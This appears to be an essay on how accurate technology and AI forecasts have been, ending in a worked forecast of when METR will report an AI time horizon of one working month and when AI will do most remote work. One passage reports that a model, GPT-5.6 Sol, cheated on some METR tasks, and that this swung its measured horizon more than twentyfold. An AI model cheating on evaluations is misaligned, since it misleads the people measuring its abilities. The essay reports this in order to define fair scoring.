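In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right on 48% of the predictions that Arb rated as difficult and Clarke on 58%, while Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong.

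Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, thinks this record is fine. He says the writers were guessing casually, and some still got about half of their predictions right. He argues that researchers who spend thousands of hours on AI forecasts should do at least as well, and that even a 50% chance of being right would justify taking those forecasts seriously. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had paid for much of that research. He admits that others might judge the same list less favorably.

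A harsher reading seems fairer on timing. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in the writer's average horizon. These undated predictions mainly test whether people can guess what technology will eventually do. Only 18 difficult predictions about technology had a definite date and a clear result, and 11 of those were right. Effort may not help much either, if nobody finds out for thirty years which kinds of effort improved forecasts.

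The inventor Ray Kurzweil did give dates, and Karnofsky cites two projects that scored predictions he made in 1999. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were rated true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, the false or weakly false ones outnumbered the true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The projects may have differed in strictness, but the simplest explanation is that Kurzweil overestimated the pace of progress, and the error grew with time.

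Institutional futurists have a similar record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional forecasting. According to a 2002 paper, about 45% of its technology forecasts were accurate. Muehlhauser examined that record in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). Karnofsky reports that Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90–95% confident and so finds them grossly overconfident. If they meant 90%, their Brier score (0–1 version) was about 0.45, and they would have done much better by saying 50% every time.

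Karnofsky replies that overconfidence and ignorance are different faults. He is right, since a forecaster who gives events a 90% chance and is right 45% of the time may still know a good deal. But we can't tell how much from a list of things the forecaster expected to happen. To measure discrimination, we would also need the things they thought unlikely, with the probabilities they gave.

### Why twenty questions can count as three

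A better-designed study of AI forecasts would still face a statistical problem. The outcomes of questions about AI tend to rise and fall together, because many of them depend on how fast the same few models improve. If every pair among *n* outcomes has a correlation of ρ, their average varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes would. This is the *effective sample size*. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.3, it is 20 / 6.7, or about 3.

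Writing more questions of the same kind hardly helps. As *n* grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between questions, so a thousand questions with a correlation of 0.3 provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones. It takes about 340 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 60%, so even an unlimited number of AI questions would be enough only if their average correlation were below about 0.003.

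Suppose 20 AI milestones each have a true chance of 30%. One forecaster says 20% for each and another says 50%. The first is closer to the truth and will have the better Brier score if fewer than 35% of the milestones happen. If the outcomes are independent, the share that happens will typically be between 20% and 40%, so the first forecaster will usually score better. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the typical range is about 3% to 57%. One unexpected advance can then push the share past 35%, giving the less accurate forecaster the better score.

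The same problem affects the persuasion tournament, where short-range accuracy barely correlated with views on long-range risk. So few independent events had occurred in AI by the time of scoring that a real link could easily have gone undetected.

Researchers can get more information by spreading questions across unrelated subjects. If the correlation between questions is 0.05, 20 questions give about as much information as 10 independent ones. But then they are measuring general forecasting skill, and have to assume that it applies to AI. They could also wait and add questions from later years, whose outcomes will reflect different surprises.

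### Scoring forecasts without waiting

The persuasion tournament's substitute for waiting was *reciprocal scoring*. In a simple version of it, two groups consider the same question separately, and each person tries to match the other group. Their error is

(p − m)²,

where *p* is the person's answer and *m* is the other group's median. Researchers can calculate this the same day, even for a question about 2100. The hope is that people who don't know what the others will say can do no better than work out the most reasonable answer, since the others are trying to do the same.

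This works only to the extent that careful people with the same evidence would agree. Suppose someone has good reason to believe that a risk is 40%, but expects the other group's median to be 10%. Their best answer is 10%, so the method penalises them for reporting the knowledge researchers most want. If both groups expect each other to give a conventional answer, they can all score well even if that answer is wrong. The choice of group also matters. On extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 3% among the tournament's experts and 0.38% among its superforecasters, so a forecast that matched one group would miss the other.

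Another substitute is to have people settle a question later by their own judgment. This still means waiting, but it makes vague questions usable. Muehlhauser's notes describe a Metaculus question about whether certain companies would produce fairly convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. No one could define "convincing" in advance, so two named people would decide, with a panel of three physicists in case they disagreed. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about AGI is similar: forecasters predict when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

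The forecaster then has to predict the judges as well as the technology. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline, the panel has an 80% chance of recognising it if it does, and a 5% chance of announcing it by mistake if it doesn't, the right forecast is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%.

Judges may also change their standards. People who have used capable AI systems for ten years may expect more of AGI than they did at the start.

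Questions that ask forecasters what share of a panel will choose an answer need careful wording, because that share is easy to confuse with the chance that the answer is right. A forecaster might be certain that AI progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Reporting that answer as a 25% chance of rapid progress would be a mistake, and averaging hundreds of such answers wouldn't correct it.

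### The reference-class objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that probabilities of an AI catastrophe lack a reference class, a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Actuaries can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from records of millions of drivers, but nobody has records of other civilisations that built advanced AI. The objection also applies to dates for AGI. A forecaster could treat AGI as one more technology that people predicted decades ahead, but the estimate would then range from 6% to 58%, depending on which novelist's record the forecaster took from Arb's figures for difficult predictions.

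Choosing a reference class is also a problem in fields with plenty of data. Of the 21 candidate countries in the 1988 nuclear questions, three (14%) tested and declared weapons within 25 years. Among all 200 or so countries, the rate would have been 1.5%. The experts still did well, because they could tell which candidates were more likely than others, whatever the overall rate was. So forecasters don't need an agreed reference class to be accurate. But we could confirm the experts' accuracy only because there were many countries to check, and we can't do that for AGI, which will arrive at most once.

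A common reply is that people can't avoid such probabilities, because their decisions imply them. Tetlock and Gardner make the general point that anyone who changes jobs or buys a house is acting on a forecast. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. A government that rejects it as poor value is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 1%. Stating this probability at least lets others challenge it.

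This is a good answer to anyone who thinks refusing to estimate a risk is neutral, but it doesn't make any particular estimate trustworthy. A decision implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold, which is often all anyone needs to know. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% support it. At a threshold of 1%, the two groups would decide differently, and neither group's record settles which to believe.

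Most precautions also reduce a risk without removing it, so what matters is the difference between two conditional forecasts. A precaution is worth its cost if

(risk without it − risk with it) × loss > cost.

Paul Poast, who also commented on the nuclear study, made a similar complaint about forecasts of world politics. A policymaker who hears that Iran has a 30% chance of going nuclear will want to know how much tighter or looser sanctions would change that. Tetlock and colleagues concede a wide gap between what forecasting research offers and what policymakers need. For AI, the gap is hard to close both because there is no reference class and because only one of two forecasts conditional on different policies can ever be scored.

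## How would a careful forecaster work through one question about AI's timing?

On 5 December 2026, a forecaster might ask when an AI system will first reach an 80% time horizon of one working month, or about 160 hours. Some of the inputs to the forecast are measurements. Those called illustrative are invented to show the method, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different values.

### Writing the question

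The question resolves on the day METR first publishes an 80% time horizon of at least 160 hours for any AI system. METR's central estimate counts regardless of its margin of error or which set of tasks METR is using by then. An estimate that METR calls unreliable doesn't count.

The question's wording also needs a rule about cheating, and here cheating counts as failure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a bigger difference than the growth the forecaster is trying to predict.

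METR may also stop publishing the number. In May, it warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks were that long. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates. A system with an 80% horizon of 160 hours might have a 50% horizon near 900 hours, so METR would need tasks that take a person more than five months.

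If METR publishes no 80% horizon for twelve months, a sensible fallback is to have three people, named in advance, resolve the question using other evaluators' results. Annulling the question would be worse, because METR is most likely to stop publishing horizons if AI systems outgrow its tasks, so annulment would mostly discard cases of fast progress. These rules are based on common sense, but the share of questions that Metaculus has had to annul shows why they are worth writing.

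### Where things stand now

The latest published value for an 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, which METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. According to Faisal, the best systems in November could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. That is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, so the forecaster has to convert it to an 80% horizon.

GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a ratio of about 5.5 that can serve as a rough conversion rate. Dividing 40 hours by this ratio gives 7.3 hours. Extending May's 3.1 hours at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports gives about 10.6 hours. A starting value of 8 hours is a reasonable compromise.

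It could be well off. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the figure at 26.7 hours for 1 September, using a broader index of AI capability. If that is right, a four-month doubling time would bring the figure to about 45 hours by December, and the wait would be about ten months shorter than calculated below.

### The outside view

Going from 8 hours to 160 is a 20-fold increase, and METR's 50% horizons show how long increases of that size have taken. On the January 2026 version of its tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. That is a 35-fold increase in 25 months, and at that pace a 20-fold increase takes 21 months. The horizon then grew 20-fold in 19 months, from o3's 121 minutes to the 40 hours reported in November. At the slower average pace of 2019 to 2025, that growth would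 have taken 28 months.

Counted from the start of December 2026, these precedents suggest a date between July 2028 and April 2029. The first may overstate AI's pace, because GPT-4's successors had to pass through task lengths of 2 to 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. But the increase since o3 was entirely above that range and was no slower.

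The Good Judgment Project's evidence supports looking for comparable cases more strongly than any other habit. But the comparison here rests on little evidence, since all three figures come from one series of measurements that METR has revised twice.

### Extending the trend

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate,

time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current).

The 160-hour target was log₂(160 ÷ 3.1) = 5.7 doublings away from the May 2026 figure of 3.1 hours. Reaching it would have taken 23 months at a four-month doubling time and 40 months at a seven-month doubling time. The target is log₂(160 ÷ 8) = 4.3 doublings away from the November figure of 8 hours.

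| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | METR's January estimate for growth since 2024 | 13 months | December 2027 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 16 months | March 2028 |
| 4.3 months | METR's January estimate for growth since 2023 | 19 months | June 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate for 2019–2025 | 30 months | June 2029 |

Outsiders have checked how much these dates depend on details of METR's method. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would shift a 17-month wait by under two months. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

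An error of that size matters less than it seems to, because the question resolves on METR's published number. If METR overstates every horizon by the same factor, the published figure still reaches 160 hours on schedule. A change in METR's method before the question resolves could throw off the forecast. The new task set in January raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, equivalent to two and a half months of progress at a four-month doubling time. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in task lengths might raise 80% horizons by another 20%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no increase to 50%.

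Evidence supports trend extrapolation. In the persuasion tournament, for example, the trend rule did well against individual forecasters. But nobody has evidence on how reliable a 20-fold extrapolation is for tasks that METR has barely begun to build.

### Three scenarios

The trend may not hold, so a forecaster can give each of three scenarios a probability and a doubling time. The values here are illustrative.

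- The trend holds, with a doubling time of 4 months (50%).
- Progress speeds up, and the doubling time falls to 2.5 months (25%).
- Progress slows, and the doubling time rises to 12 months (25%).

The case for a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also no shorter than METR's January estimate for the period since 2024, so the acceleration doesn't yet show in the time horizons. For these reasons, the speed-up gets a probability of 25% here rather than 50%.

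METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, and no period it has measured had a doubling time near 12 months. The 25% given to a slowdown reflects general reasons for doubt, such as limits on money and computing power, or governments deciding to slow development. Experiments give some support to averaging over scenarios, but the forecaster chooses the weights by judgment.

METR's two latest sets of horizons came out about six months apart, so a system that crosses the threshold at a random time between updates would have its figure published three months later on average. Adding those three months gives total waits of 14 months if progress speeds up, 20 if the trend holds and 55 if it slows.

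The forecaster should estimate a spread of dates within each scenario, then average the probabilities across scenarios. Averaging these three numbers into a single date would be a mistake, because the result, 27 months or March 2029, matches none of the scenarios.

### Widening the range

Earlier forecasts of the time horizon suggest how wide that spread should be. In January 2026 Cotra expected the best 50% horizon to grow from 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about 5.1 months. The 40 hours reported in November imply a doubling time of about 3.4 months, so the pace was 1.5 times as fast as she forecast.

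AI 2027 made a similar error in the other direction. By one commenter's reading under tdo's post, the scenario's accelerating curve predicted an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, up from 15 minutes that spring. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours in May 2026, so each doubling took about 1.6 times as long as the curve implied.

Two errors are a small sample, but they justify assuming that each scenario's wait is typically off by a factor of 1.5 either way. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the chance of resolution within *t* months, in a scenario with a middle wait of *m* months, is

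Φ(ln(t ÷ m) ÷ ln 1.5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, available in any spreadsheet. The end of 2027 is 13 months away. If the trend holds, *m* is 20 and the formula gives 14%.

| Resolved by the end of | Speeds up (25%) | Holds (50%) | Slows (25%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 43% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| 2028 | 92% | 71% | 3% | 59% |
| 2029 | 99% | 94% | 16% | 76% |
| 2031 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

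The combined forecast has a 10th percentile of October 2027, a median of September 2028 and a 90th percentile of January 2032. The median falls within the outside view's range, which is mildly reassuring, though both use the same data. The late tail comes almost entirely from the slowdown scenario, so the 90th percentile is only as reliable as the guess of a 12-month doubling time. Strong evidence shows that people's ranges tend to be too narrow, but support for 1.5 as the right correction is much weaker.

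### From the benchmark to remote work

Someone planning a career may care less about METR's number than about when AI will do most remote work, meaning more than half of the hours that people worked remotely in 2026. That will presumably take longer, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can usually check the answers.

AI systems do much worse on tasks from real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how coding agents perform on the company's own research. They completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help, reports Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but success varied a great deal by type of task, and they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026),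 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Results on METR's new judgment tasks are similar. In one, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam tries to measure the gap between performance on METR's tasks and on companies' internal work. The models' time horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes on internal work at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since some real assignments may be impossible for anyone. If 15% were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

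If the gap stays at 33 to 41 times, a system that reaches 160 hours on METR's tasks will have a horizon of only four or five hours on real work. Reaching a month on real work would take about five more doublings, which is 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months and five years if it doubles every twelve. Companies then need time to adopt the systems, and remote jobs outside software may lag further. An illustrative delay of four years, with a 10% chance of less than 16 months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years, seems reasonable. Adding this delay to the benchmark forecast, as if the two were independent, gives these dates.

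| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR publishes 160 hours | October 2027 | September 2028 | January 2032 |
| Further gap (illustrative) | 1.3 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| AI does most remote work | End of 2029 | Mid-2033 | 2041 |

The final range is nearly twelve years wide. Learning the exact date of the benchmark milestone would narrow it by only about one year, because the gap alone has a range of almost eleven years. More work on doubling times would therefore do little to improve this forecast.

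There is evidence for a gap, but its four-year length is mostly guesswork. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used a stricter definition of AGI, and its answers put the chance of AGI at even odds only in the late 2050s. A forecaster who trusts that panel should mainly lengthen their estimate of the gap, because METR's benchmark alone would not easily explain such late dates.

### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

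Before the next results arrive, the forecaster should write down what each possible result would imply for the forecast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had written that very fast progress in 2025 might look like a 50% horizon of about 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate but not much faster. Without the 8-hour figure for comparison, GPT-5's result could have been mistaken for a sign of very fast progress, because it was a new record.

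For the working-month question, an obvious indicator is the best 80% horizon that METR has published by June 2027. Six months of growth from 8 hours would bring it to about 42 hours if progress speeds up, 23 if the trend holds and 11 if it slows. The middle three columns of the table give illustrative chances of each result in each scenario. The last column gives the new forecast after the scenarios' probabilities are updated with Bayes' rule.

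| Best 80% horizon by June 2027 | Speeds up | Holds | Slows | New chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 32 hours | 60% | 25% | 5% | 79% |
| 16 to 32 hours | 30% | 50% | 25% | 64% |
| Less than 16 hours | 10% | 25% | 70% | 36% |

The last column averages 59% when weighted by the probability of each of the three results, which matches today's forecast, as it should. The expected movement is about 15 points, so the indicator is worth watching. The calculation moves the forecast slightly too little because it changes only the weights on the scenarios, while a very high figure should also shorten the wait within each scenario.

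The forecast for remote work needs its own indicator. If OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success rises from 16 minutes to more than two hours by the end of 2027, the forecaster might cut the median gap from four years to two and a half. If the horizon is still under half an hour then, the forecaster might widen the gap to eight years. These adjustments are illustrative too.

If METR's best 80% horizon in June 2027 is 12 hours, the forecaster raises the chance of a slowdown from 25% to 54% and makes the change promised in December.

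| Log entry | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | 18% | 59% | 76% | Starting value of 8 hours, trend most likely to hold |
| 1 June 2027 (invented) | 9% | 36% | 52% | METR reported 12 hours |

The median moves from September 2028 to November 2029. If METR then publishes a horizon of 160 hours in March 2029, the answers for the three deadlines are no, no and yes. On the 0–1 version of the Brier score, the December forecasts average 0.15 and the June forecasts 0.12, so the update helped a little. But the three deadlines all concern one event, so they amount to little more than a single test.

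The forecaster should also log the inputs, because a score doesn't show which of them was wrong. Cotra had recorded a starting value of five hours and her reasons for choosing the growth rate. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, she could see that the starting value had been fine but the growth rate was too low. Nobody has tested whether keeping such a log improves forecasts that take years to resolve, but each entry takes only a few minutes and makes it harder for forecasters to misremember their earlier views.
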